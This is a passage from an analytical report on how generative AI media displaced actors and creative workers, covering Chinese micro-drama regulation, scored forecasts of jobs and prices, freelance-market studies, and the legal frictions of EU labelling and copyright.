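Because the classes depend on budget, the regulation may favour AI. A family drama that costs 1 million yuan to film could need official approval, while an AI version of the same script at 100,000 yuan might need only the platform's. The regulation leaves the exact budget limits to the regulator, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

In September the NRTA announced that platforms had removed 68,000 micro-dramas during the year and that over 90 per cent of the removed material came from AI dramas (陈, 2026, *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*). AI dramas were also over 90 per cent of releases by the regulator's count, so the removals are not evidence that AI dramas broke the rules more often than filmed ones.

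In early November an NRTA official summed up the policy as supporting live action and regulating AI. Platforms must have a person review every title before release. With about 1,800 new titles a day, each 100 minutes long, watching each one once would take 3,000 hours a day, which is the work of 375 people on eight-hour shifts. At 50 yuan an hour, the review would cost about 83 yuan a title. That is too little to affect a producer's choice, though rejecting or delaying many titles could. In November the NRTA also began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic dramas.

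Douyin announced on 10 November that it would add 20 to 30 per cent to the income of qualifying live-action series, up to 100,000 yuan each. Filming the 80-episode drama in the example costs 350,000 yuan more than making it with AI. The largest bonus would cover less than a third of that difference, and only for a series that had already found paying viewers.

### Why the rules came after the switch

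Speed is part of the explanation, because Seedance 2.0 appeared in February and the NRTA adopted its regulation in July. That was quick for a government, but most producers had already stopped filming by then. Officials had also been working on micro-dramas for other reasons, and only a small part of the regulation concerns AI. 钛媒体's *《微短剧发展管理办法》今起正式施行* reports that the regulation replaced weaker guidance documents. A new classification system had already taken effect at the start of the year.

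The government also wanted the industry to grow. The five-year plan that began in 2026 names micro-dramas as an emerging cultural business, and officials promote AI in most parts of the economy, so the regulator had little reason to block AI dramas before they caused trouble. Its public complaints have mostly been about vulgar content, copied stories and faces used without permission, problems that became more visible as the number of titles rose. Actors had no union contract like the American one that they could have used to demand rules earlier.

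None of the new measures sets a minimum wage for actors or requires a producer to hire any. A producer can comply with all of them by generating a cast that resembles no real person, labelling each episode and waiting for a reviewer to watch it. Hengdian does not seem to expect filming to return to its old volume. In October it waived the rent on more than 130 studios and agreed to build an AI production service with ByteDance's cloud division. It also lets tourists star in their own short dramas for 388 yuan. On the busiest day of the October holiday it had up to 80 bookings, worth about 31,000 yuan. A professional crew with a budget of 500,000 yuan for a week would spend about 71,000 yuan a day.

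## Published forecasts and what happened

Several published forecasts about AI and creative work had target dates in 2025 or 2026. It helps to check their predictions of price, technical ability, adoption and employment separately, because a forecaster can be right about the software but wrong about its effect on jobs.

### Projecting a price

The halving-time formula assumes that a price falls by the same proportion every year. Wright's law links the fall to experience instead. The American engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. If X is everything produced so far and X₀ is the total at the start,

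p = p₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

With b at 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 per cent. When output grows at a steady rate, the doublings come at regular intervals and both rules predict the same prices. Their predictions differ when production speeds up. If the total amount of AI video ever generated grew sixteenfold in a year, or four doublings, Wright's law would predict a 59 per cent fall in cost, however slowly the price had fallen before.

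Video companies don't publish their total output, so outsiders can't properly apply Wright's law, which predicts cost from that output. They probably lose little accuracy by forecasting from time instead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both rules on historical data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one rule predicted too low a price, the other usually did too.

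Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors in forecasts of technology costs. They collected the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. From each possible starting year, they projected the trend of the previous five years and compared the result with actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

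In their basic model, the logarithm of the price changes each year by an average amount, μ, plus a random shock. Later years don't cancel the shock, so errors build up. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the typical error in the logarithm after τ years is

σ = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from accumulated shocks, and the second comes from errors in estimating the trend. When the record is short, the second term soon becomes the larger one. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On average, the shock size K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

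The cheapest generated video from any company cost 5 cents a second in September 2024 and 2 cents in August 2026. The price fell 38 per cent a year, about as fast as transistor prices in Farmer and Lafond's data. On a logarithmic scale the rate is 0.48 a year, which gives a K of about 0.38, and two years of prices give an m of 2.

| Years after August 2026 | Central forecast, cents per second | 95% range, cents per second |
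|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.06 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 to 4.2 |

After three years, the top of the range is about 60 times the bottom and well above the August 2026 price. The range is probably still too narrow. Successive shocks tended to push in the same direction, so the squared errors in the real data were about twice as large as the basic model predicts. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement.

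Many producers could ignore this uncertainty. With seven attempts per shot and $200 of labour per finished minute, as in the earlier example, the total cost per minute in three years would be about $200 to $216. A price forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of 60 and still give nearly the right total.

### Which tasks are worth automating

Many studies of AI and jobs count the tasks that software could do. In January 2024, Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT and other institutions studied which of those tasks a company would save money by automating with computer vision, software that interprets images. For each task, they estimated the accuracy required, the cost of building and running such a system, and how much of the workers' pay it would save.

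"Beyond AI Exposure: Which Tasks are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?" found that automation made economic sense for only 23 per cent of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Software could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, which is less than the system would cost.

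*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar approach to study when a company does better by automating only part of a task. It covers more than 420 tasks and estimates how complex each one is for the software. For example, checking whether 20 items are working takes 20 simple judgements, while identifying an animal may take one judgement among 500 species. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates, so they are rough.

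The 23 per cent figure never covered generated media and is now mostly of historical interest. It assumed that a company would pay for its own system, but a producer can now buy synthetic video by the second.

### Entertainment jobs by 2026

In late 2023, the consulting firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries. Almost two-thirds expected generative AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their divisions within three years. The firm combined the answers with estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI and forecast in *Future Unscripted* (2024) that 203,800 American jobs would be "disrupted" by 2026.

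| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | "Disrupted" by 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% |
| Games | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% |

In the forecast, a job counts as disrupted when AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant number of its tasks, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). An animator who has lost her job would count, and so might one who keeps it but does half the work with software. No official statistic measures disruption in this sense, so nobody can say whether the forecast was right. The Animation Guild, a union, was among the groups that commissioned the forecast, and these groups had an interest in drawing attention to the threat.

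CVL expected disruption to 39,500 film and television jobs in California. Los Angeles County had lost about 42,000 film and sound recording jobs by the end of 2024, but AI had little to do with that loss, so comparing the forecast with total employment would be misleading.

The managers' answers about their own companies also raise doubts. Three-quarters said generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, yet only a quarter of the companies had an AI programme. Some managers may have been counting informal uses, or crediting AI with cuts they would have made anyway.

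The survey's technical predictions are easier to check. About 44 per cent of respondents thought AI would be able to produce convincing foreign-language dubbing for film or television by 2026. Software can now do this for some material, but Amazon's withdrawn dubs show that distributors can't yet rely on it without careful review.

### Creators' income by 2028

CISAC, an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, commissioned a forecast of creators' income rather than their jobs. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) puts 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. According to IBC, translators and adaptors who work on dubbing and subtitles face the largest loss, at 56 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for screenwriters and directors.

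PMP Strategy's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* is based on market data, comparisons with similar markets, and interviews with producers, creators, technology companies and the societies that collect creators' royalties. Those societies belong to CISAC, which paid for the study and used the results to call for new rules on AI.

The forecast is not due for two years, but the royalty societies' accounts for 2026 should give a rough indication of whether it is on course. If translators' income fell steadily by 56 per cent over the four years from the end of 2024, it would be down by about a third by the end of 2026. The forecast covers translators but not dubbing actors, so it could prove right even if distributors kept hiring full casts.

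### Katzenberg on animation and Shapiro on Hollywood

Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded the animation studio DreamWorks, made a bolder prediction at a conference in Singapore on 9 November 2023. He said that an animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and that within three years a world-class one would need less than a tenth of that, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*. TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* described the prediction in terms of cost, which differs from labor and time because a film's budget also pays for its stars and music. Katzenberg said he based the prediction on his experience as a producer, and he gave no published calculation.

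Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 years of work, so the forecast required a film made with less than a tenth of that, or 250 years. The deadline passed in November 2026, and no major studio seems to have released such a film. State of AI, a website that tracks predictions, discusses a budget saving of about two-thirds in connection with *Critterz*, an animated feature made with AI, but that would still be well short of 90 per cent. Small teams in China make AI serials with very little labour, but few people would call them world-class animation.

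Katzenberg may have been more accurate about the software than about how studios would use it. Executives interviewed for McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* expected efficiency gains of as much as 80 to 90 per cent in visual effects and 3D models. But one pointed out that when effects got cheaper in the past, studios spent the savings on better-looking films. If artists became ten times as productive and a studio wanted four times as much detail, the film would still need 40 per cent of the original work, or 1,000 years.

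In *Fear and Loathing (and Hype and Reality) in Los Angeles*, the media analyst Doug Shapiro argued that cheap video would mainly help creators outside Hollywood, who were already drawing viewers away from it. He expected the big studios to use AI for tasks like concept art, effects and dubbing, but to struggle with the video generators that could save them the most. NAB Amplify summarises the obstacles he saw as labour relations, unsettled copyright law and technical limits. In February 2025, Shapiro published *How Far Will AI Video Go?*, which set out scenarios based on how good the software became and how much of it audiences would accept.

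Shapiro's argument has held up well. The largest switch to generated video came in Chinese micro-dramas, at the cheap end of the market, while American studios negotiated restrictions with the actors' union. But he gave no date or number in these arguments, so they were harder to disprove than Katzenberg's forecast. Studios have also used more generated shots than he might have expected, for example in *The Eternaut* and *House of David*.

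McKinsey has since forecast, in *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, that AI will influence about 20 per cent of spending on original content within five years. "Influence" could cover anything from a cheaper storyboard to a synthetic cast, so this forecast may be as hard to score as CVL's.

### Questions about AI-made films

Forecasting platforms make their questions less vague by defining in advance what would count as the event happening. In 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a major streaming service would release an AI-generated film or episode before September. When Marvel's *Secret Invasion* came out with AI-generated opening credits, the organisers ruled that AI in a small part of a programme was not enough. The television maker TCL later premiered a group of AI-generated films for its own streaming service, as described in 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere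 of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies*.

Two questions come from Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book* required a reasonably entertaining film made from plain text in 2025. *Will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* requires something comparable to a big-budget studio film by early 2028. The other two, *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) and *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023), come from Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts.

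| Event | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI film or episode on a major service before September 2023 | no figure available | no qualifying title known |
| Entertaining one-hour film from a book in 2025 | 20% | no qualifying program known |
| High-quality film from a prompt by early 2028 | 38%, in 2025 | not yet due |
| Wholly AI-made film tops a streaming service | median June 2029 | has not happened |
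| Wholly AI-made film wins critical acclaim | median July 2030 | has not happened |

The Metaculus forecasts are very uncertain. Forecasters gave the streaming hit a 25 per cent chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 25 per cent chance of arriving after July 2038. For the 2028 question, the forecasting company FutureSearch thinks it possible that a language model could write the script and control separate video, voice and music software, but doubts that such a system could match a studio film's storytelling and continuity by the deadline.

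Individuals were often more optimistic. In 2023 the film director Joe Russo predicted a fully AI-generated film within two years, and AInauten's *“Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be a Fully AI-Generated Movie* judged three years later that he had been wrong. In late 2025 Tianwei Yin, a researcher at the start-up Reve, told Scientific American (*AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*) that he expected software to generate five minutes of video at a time by the following year, and an hour not long afterwards. A year later, commercial models were usually limited to 15 or 30 seconds at a time, although producers could join clips together.

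These questions would have been a poor warning of lost acting work because they cover feature films made almost entirely by software, and a producer can replace a whole cast while people still write, direct and edit. Most Chinese micro-drama producers stopped filming before any of the long-range questions had come close to a "yes".

### What happened on freelance platforms

The best measurements of lost creative work come from websites where clients hire freelancers. These sites record every job advertisement, and clients can change their minds quickly. Researchers usually compare work that AI can do with work that it can't, before and after a new tool appears:

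effect = (change in exposed work) − (change in other work)

If advertisements for writers fell by 40 per cent and those for less exposed work fell by 10 per cent, the estimated effect would be a fall of 30 percentage points. This assumes that advertisements for both kinds of work would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, review the main studies, which the table lists by their lead researchers. The dates for Liu's study come from the original paper, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023).

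| Lead researcher | Data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui | freelancers' job histories on Upwork | jobs −2%, earnings −5% a month | similar losses |
| Demirci | job advertisements on a large platform | writing −30% | graphic design and 3D modelling down by at least 10% |
| Teutloff | 3 million advertisements, January 2021 to September 2023 | writing and translation −20% to −50% | not reported in the review |
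| Liu | all advertisements, bids and payments, September 2021 to August 2023 | fewer writing and translation jobs | no effect found |

The studies all found that writers and translators lost work, but their estimates of how much differ. Part of the difference may come from whether they counted total jobs or jobs per remaining freelancer. If the number of jobs fell by 30 per cent and 29 per cent of freelancers left, those who stayed would have only about 1 per cent fewer jobs each.

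The studies disagree more seriously about images. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that Liu's team attributed the lack of an effect to the narrow scope of the image tools then available. Another study in the review looked at a website where designers compete for commissions. After the site introduced an automatic logo generator, many weaker designers left, while stronger ones kept working on complex projects.

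*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most. The interviews show that the same person can work faster with AI and also lose clients, but with only 30 of them, they can't show how common this is.

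These studies mostly end in 2023, before video generators were very useful. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) extends into 2025. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI appears to create work for freelancers. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, advertisements for content writing fell more than twice as fast as advertisements overall. Over roughly the same period, advertisements for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace.

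A gain relative to total advertisements does not necessarily mean more video work, because the total was falling. If the total fell by a quarter, a category that gained a third relative to it would have as many advertisements as before. Chin and colleagues also measure people's direct use of AI, but only through ChatGPT conversations, so their data leave out videos made with Veo or Seedance. This may partly explain their finding that people do little video work with AI themselves.

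More job advertisements for video work could even be a sign of substitution. Among job advertisements that involve AI, video production took a growing share between 2023 and 2025. When a client hires one freelancer to generate a commercial, Upwork's count rises by one job. The actors and camera crew the client no longer needs were probably never on Upwork, so the count would miss their lost work.

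The newest figures do not fit one of CVL's predictions. Its managers named 3D modellers as vulnerable about twice as often as illustrators. But from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, art and illustration's share of Upwork advertisements fell from 1.24 to 1.10 per cent, while 3D modelling's rose slightly. The 3D category includes engineering drawings, so this is only a rough check on a prediction about the entertainment industry.

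None of these studies gives a separate result for voice actors. The main evidence for that group is still surveys of people who believe they have lost work.

### Official employment data

Government statistics cover far more people but so far show much smaller effects. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, that found no systematic difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI. It also cites Danish research that found AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effects in Denmark at less than 1 per cent, but also report that American companies adopting AI cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 per cent.

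These averages are a poor measure of what happened to performers. Suppose one American worker in 3,000 is an actor and a survey reaches 50,000 workers. It would include about 17 actors. If a fifth of all actors lost their jobs, the number of working actors in the survey would fall by three or four, which could easily happen by chance. Employers' payroll records are more complete but leave out the self-employed. CVL acknowledged both problems and warned that its own figures missed gig workers and freelancers, who are especially easy to replace.

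An actor whose work falls from 60 days a year to 20 may still call herself an actor in a survey, so employment figures might not show the lost work.

Even perfect figures would need a fair baseline year. Film production in 2023 was unusually low because of the strikes, so comparing 2026 with 2023 could hide a real loss. Comparing it with 2022 would exaggerate AI's effect, because streaming companies were still making an unusually large number of series. Lake (2025) reported in Fortune that competition between them had also pushed up production costs. A studio can respond to high costs by making fewer programmes, with or without AI.

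Freelance platforms also boomed during the pandemic. If clients had hired an unusually large number of writers in 2021, demand for writing would have fallen further than demand for other work even without ChatGPT. Demirci's team found that demand fell more for types of work where online searches for ways to use ChatGPT were more common. This supports AI as a cause but doesn't rule out other causes.

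### Which kinds of forecast did better

Short-range forecasts of adoption were the most accurate. American advertisers predicted quite well how much their use of AI in video advertisements would grow, and the analyst who extended the trend in Steam's AI labels was only slightly too cautious. Both forecasts covered only a year or two and started from what companies were already doing.

Forecasters correctly predicted that prices would fall, but it is hard to score their forecasts more precisely. In late 2025, analysts thought video models could become five times as efficient within a year, which implied a cost of about 26 cents for a ten-second Sora clip. By August 2026, one company was selling ten seconds of video for about 20 cents, but nobody seems to have tested whether it was as good as Sora's.

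Most forecasts of when AI would be able to generate whole films were too early. So far, crowd forecasts of around 2029 or 2030 look more sensible than those of the film-makers and researchers who expected such films within a year or two.

Job forecasts did worst, partly because statisticians don't count "disrupted" jobs or income "at risk". The forecasts also drew attention to the wrong places. CVL studied American companies and Katzenberg talked about expensive animation, but the sharpest fall in acting work came in a Chinese industry that neither mentioned.

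## What predicted adoption: price, quality, law and reputation

The list price of synthetic media is lower than what people charge in every market covered so far, but only Chinese micro-drama producers are known to have stopped hiring performers on a large scale. In the table, a question mark marks an entry based on an assumption, one company's statement or an incomplete count.

| Market | List price below human rate | Full cost below human rate | Adoption | Main friction | People replaced or output grew |
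|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2018 | by 2023 (?) | 5% of US titles, 0.03% of revenue, 2025 (?) | listeners' reluctance | mostly growth |
| Dubbing of online video | by 2023 | December 2024 | 6 million daily viewers, December 2025 | little | almost all growth |
| Dubbing of drama | by 2023 | about 2025, small markets only (?) | trials, several withdrawn, 2025–26 | bad reviews, consent | unclear (?) |
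| Video advertising | by September 2024 | 2025 (?) | AI used in about a quarter of ads, 2025 | weaker response, labels | both, shares unknown (?) |
| Fashion images | by July 2023 | late 2024 (?) | 70% of Zalando's campaign images, late 2024 (?) | consent for replicas | some replacement (?) |
| American film extras | by September 2024 | 2025, wide shots only (?) | no public count | union contract | unknown |
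| Game voices | 2018 | by December 2023 (?) | 2.3% of Steam releases since 2024 (?) | players' hostility | mostly growth, some replacement in hits (?) |
| Chinese micro-dramas | by September 2024 | February 2026 (?) | weekly film crews at Hengdian down 67% in the year to October 2026 | little before September 2026 | both, on a large scale |

The list price had fallen below the human rate in all eight markets by September 2024, so it cannot explain why adoption has differed among them since. It also predicted the timing of adoption poorly. Micro-drama producers switched about 17 months after cheap generated video went on sale, while audiobook publishers have had cheap generated speech for eight years.

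The dates for full cost fit better, but some of them are circular because they rest on adoption itself. For example, the best evidence that AI became the cheaper way to make a micro-drama in February 2026 is that so many producers stopped filming around then.

### Rival explanations

The size of the price gap does not reliably predict adoption. By the figures used earlier, an audiobook costs about 3.2 times as much with a human narrator as with a synthetic one, and an 80-episode micro-drama costs about 3.3 times as much to film as to generate. Yet audiobook publishers have barely adopted synthetic narration, while micro-drama producers switched to generated video within a year.

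The saving is more informative when compared with the revenue that a worse product could lose. Most of the figures below come from the invented examples in earlier sections, but the audiobook's revenue is a new assumption and the micro-drama figures come from Chinese news reports.

| Production | Saving from AI | Revenue or media spending at stake | Loss that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
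| Large game | $875,000 | $150 million | 0.6% |
| Small game | $8,000 | $300,000 | 2.7% |
| National commercial | $157,700 | $3 million | 5% |
| Ten-hour audiobook | $2,760 | $20,000 | 14% |
| Film dub for a small market | $5,220 | $20,000 | 26% |
| Successful micro-drama, before Hongguo cut its payments | 350,000 yuan | 1.25 million yuan | 28% |
| Successful micro-drama, after the cut | 350,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan | 70% |

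Micro-dramas are at the bottom of this table, where a producer can tolerate the largest loss, and they are also where most producers switched. Hongguo's cut in payments raised the tolerable loss from 28 to 70 per cent without changing the cost of generated video.

AI dramas may have lost even more than that, however. Over the Spring Festival, the average live-action title had about 1,250 times as many plays as the average AI title. Many of the AI titles were cheap experiments, so a careful AI version of a good script would have done better than the average. But the gap is so large that some producers probably switched without working out what they would lose.

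Differences in the quality each market needs would explain why micro-dramas adopted synthetic media before feature films did, since faults are harder to see in short episodes on a phone than on a cinema screen. The timing of adoption also fits, because Seedance 2.0 was better than earlier models but no cheaper. YouTube is a partial exception, as its creators accept dubs they cannot check. They probably do so because a bad dub in a language they did not previously serve loses them almost no revenue. The quality a market needs therefore depends partly on the revenue at stake.

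Performers' share of the budget predicts very little about adoption. Narration accounts for about half the cost of an audiobook, and actors account for 39 per cent of the cost of the hypothetical film dub. Leading actors took a similar share of some micro-drama budgets, at 40 or 50 per cent. Micro-dramas differ in how much other spending is saved when the actors are replaced, because a producer who generates the cast also needs no camera crew, costumes or studio.

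Union coverage fits the American evidence on adoption, since SAG-AFTRA has contracts for films, commercials and major games, while micro-drama actors had no comparable agreement. But AI narration still earns very little, even though self-published authors face no union. Unions are also strongest in expensive productions, where even a small loss of revenue would cancel the saving from using AI.

Familiar performers are harder to replace. German viewers complained when Netflix changed the voices of characters they knew, and anime fans complained about *Banana Fish* partly because they care about voice acting. But fame did not protect the leading actors in micro-dramas, whose rising fees made AI look even cheaper. Extras should have been the easiest to replace because audiences hardly know them, but nobody has published the figures that would test this.

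YouTube and ByteDance promoted synthetic media, and both saw rapid adoption. Amazon gave authors free narration, and the AI-narrated catalogue grew quickly, but listeners did not take it up. A platform's support therefore seems to be a much better predictor of how much synthetic media people will make than of how much others will watch or hear.

The last explanation is that well-known companies are more likely to be blamed for bad AI work. Viewers swipe past a bad micro-drama, and few learn who made it. Amazon, McDonald's and Coca-Cola are widely recognised, and all three have withdrawn AI work or moved away from it after complaints. Kalshi is an exception, since it was little known and gained publicity from a strange AI commercial. Coca-Cola's own choices are better evidence than any comparison between companies, because it returned to filming people for its Christmas campaign while its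 Fanta brand was still using AI.

Eight markets are too few to choose between seven explanations. A formula with a constant and one weight for each explanation has eight adjustable numbers, so it could fit eight outcomes perfectly even if the explanations were wrong. The markets also overlap, since several use the same video models and Amazon appears in more than one.

Some of the explanations always occur together in these cases. American films combine union contracts, well-known actors and large revenues, so the table cannot show which slowed adoption. In China, software improved and payments for filmed dramas fell within months of each other.

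Comparisons within a single market would help more than adding a ninth market. If producers replaced non-union extras much faster than union extras on the same films, the union contract would be the likely reason. Douyin's new bonus for live-action dramas offers another test. If filming recovers where the bonus applies, while the software keeps improving, payments probably mattered more in 2026 than the quality of generated video.

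### What each friction does

A friction may add a cost to every production, raise the expected loss, forbid a method or only delay it. Cheaper generation can overcome some of these, and there is a simple limit to how much it can help. Let m be what a producer currently saves by using AI, before counting a new friction that costs F. The producer will hire people if F is larger than m. Making generation free would save another p × n, the list price times the number of attempts, so a price fall can reverse the decision only if

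m < F < m + p × n

For the hypothetical film dub, m is $5,220 and generation costs $180. A fall in the generation price therefore matters only if friction adds between $5,220 and $5,400 in costs.

Further falls in the price of generation could affect adoption more in video. Suppose a 100-minute series costs 500,000 yuan to film, while an AI version costs 50,000 yuan in wages and 200,000 yuan in computing, based on the 2,000 yuan a minute reported for *Guixu*. The AI version saves 250,000 yuan, and would save 450,000 if generation were free. If other obstacles to using AI cost the producer between 250,000 and 450,000 yuan, a large enough fall in the price of generation could make the AI version the cheaper option.

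Consent usually adds a fixed cost. An American advertiser pays an extra half session fee to use an actor's digital replica. In the earlier example, this fee is about $525 with contributions, which is too small to cancel a saving of $157,700 even if prices don't fall.

Damages raise the expected loss. Under the SAG-AFTRA film agreement, a large award could outweigh the saving even if the synthetic performer cost nothing.

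The same agreement forbids producers to use replicas to avoid hiring extras, however cheap the replicas become. But bans work only if somebody enforces them. People who clone the voice of the Chinese narrator Shen Anyu run so little risk that the ban adds only a small expected loss. A ban on copying an actor's face also leaves producers free to generate a face that resembles nobody.

China requires a person to review every micro-drama before release, which mainly causes delay. Cheaper generation does not shorten the review queue and could lengthen it by increasing the number of titles submitted, but the requirement poses no other obstacle to a producer who can wait.

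### The European labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required labels on many kinds of synthetic media. A law that came into force six days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027 but, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, left the labelling duties almost unchanged. Its one concession gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to start adding marks that other software can detect.

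Those marks are the software company's responsibility. A business that uses the software cannot rely on the hidden mark and must also tell its audience, visibly or audibly, when the result is a deepfake. The rule does not cover personal use, but somebody who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a business, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. YouTube creators who earn advertising income therefore seem to be covered. They do not have to label anything they generated before August.

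The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered material that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) include anyone who could plausibly exist, so the definition can cover a synthetic performer who copies no existing person. The guidelines' examples treat the markets very differently.

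| Use of AI | What the guidelines expect |
|---|---|
| Synthetic shoppers demonstrate a product in a sales video | full label |
| A synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product | full label |
| A film contains a digital replica of a dead actor | a label that does not spoil the film |
| A cloned voice plays a fictional character in an audiobook or game | no deepfake label, if nobody is misled about who is narrating |
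| Real actors perform in front of a generated background | no deepfake label |
| Talking mice advertise cheese | no deepfake label |

According to the guidelines, generated background scenes are unlikely to mislead a film audience, but fully generated actors probably will. Generated extras fall somewhere between the two, with a blurred stadium crowd closer to scenery and a synthetic diner at the next table closer to an actor.

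Article 50 requires disclosure of AI use but does not restrict that use, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) points out. Adding the label costs almost nothing, so it affects the threshold mainly through the audience's reaction. It is therefore a bigger obstacle for advertisers, who need the full label and may lose clicks because of it, than for film producers, who can choose a discreet one.

Unlike New York's law, it covers digital replicas as well as synthetic performers, so using a real model's replica does not avoid the label. Its penalties are also far higher than New York's, at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. If a label would cost an advertiser €1.38 million in lost response, the same number as in the earlier example, hiding the AI would save money only if the chance of a €15 million fine were below about 9 per cent.

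However, the maximum fine is a poor guide to what a regulator would impose for one unlabelled commercial. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they can take a small company's size into account. If the usual fine were €100,000, the same advertiser would have little financial reason to comply.

### Who owns a generated character

Producers who use purely generated material in the United States may be unable to stop others from copying it, because American copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refused to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his software had made on its own. A federal appeals court agreed with the Office, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case without giving a reason (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Supreme Court's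 decision leaves the rule in place, but the Court could still consider the question in another case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

Few producers are in Thaler's position, because people usually write the script, choose the shots and edit the result. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows copyright in work made with AI's help but leaves how much a person must contribute to be judged case by case.

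A case in Colorado may clarify how much human direction copyright requires. Jason Allen generated an image from text prompts, edited it in Photoshop and sued after the Copyright Office refused to register it. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, so the Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard. The government replies that his prompts were only ideas and that the software made the expressive choices. It also says he could have registered his Photoshop edits if he had given up any claim to the generated parts. Both sides asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expected the ruling to be the first to address the question of human direction directly. The judge does not seem to have ruled yet.

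Ownership of AI-generated characters can matter commercially, as a dispute over a popular children's character shows. Tung Tung Sahur is a wooden drum with a face, arms and a baseball bat. A young Indonesian, Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. The character appears in *Steal a Brainrot*, one of the most popular games on Roblox. When the French company representing Indrastata asked for a licence, the game's maker went to court instead, arguing that nobody owns an AI-generated character.

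NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* reports that the French company has responded with a trademark claim, which may let the court avoid the copyright question. The company has not tried to register a US copyright but wants to preserve its rights elsewhere. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, thinks the character could have a chance at copyright because the standard for originality is low.

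The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it is an open question whether existing characters created by people will receive the same legal protection when they appear in AI-generated works.

Weak copyright lowers the revenue from a generated work without raising its cost, so it matters more the longer the work will earn money. An advertiser loses little if others copy a commercial that runs for six weeks, and may even gain free publicity. A film studio, however, hopes to sell sequels, toys and games for decades. Suppose a synthetic cast saves a studio $5 million on a film whose characters could later earn $50 million in licences. If the studio would lose all the licence income without copyright, a 10 per cent chance of losing protection cancels the saving.

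The difficulty of copyrighting generated work gives producers a reason to keep employing some people, though not necessarily actors. A studio can strengthen its copyright claim by having an artist draw the character or a writer develop the story before the software generates anything. Cheaper generation doesn't solve the problem, because it also lowers costs for anyone copying the work.

### The case for forecasting from cost

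Someone who forecasts from cost can accept that all these frictions exist and still see most of them as delays. On this view, audiences get used to synthetic media, lawmakers write rules for an industry that has already changed, and producers who held out eventually follow their cheaper competitors.

Chinese micro-dramas are the best evidence that producers can adopt synthetic media before audiences approve of it or the law settles. Producers stopped filming while audiences still preferred live action, and months before the first national regulation of the format took effect. A forecaster who had waited for either condition would have predicted the switch too late.

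Cost also looks like a better predictor of adoption when it is measured per finished minute instead of by list price. Seedance 2.0's list price was not low, but if the brokerage's figures for usable clips are right, the model cut the cost of generating a finished minute by 78 per cent. A forecaster tracking that cost would have seen it fall just before the switch.

Some evidence suggests that hostility fades. In the meta-analysis of consumers' responses, aversion to AI had nearly vanished in the most recent studies, and *Arc Raiders* sold well despite complaints about its synthetic voices.

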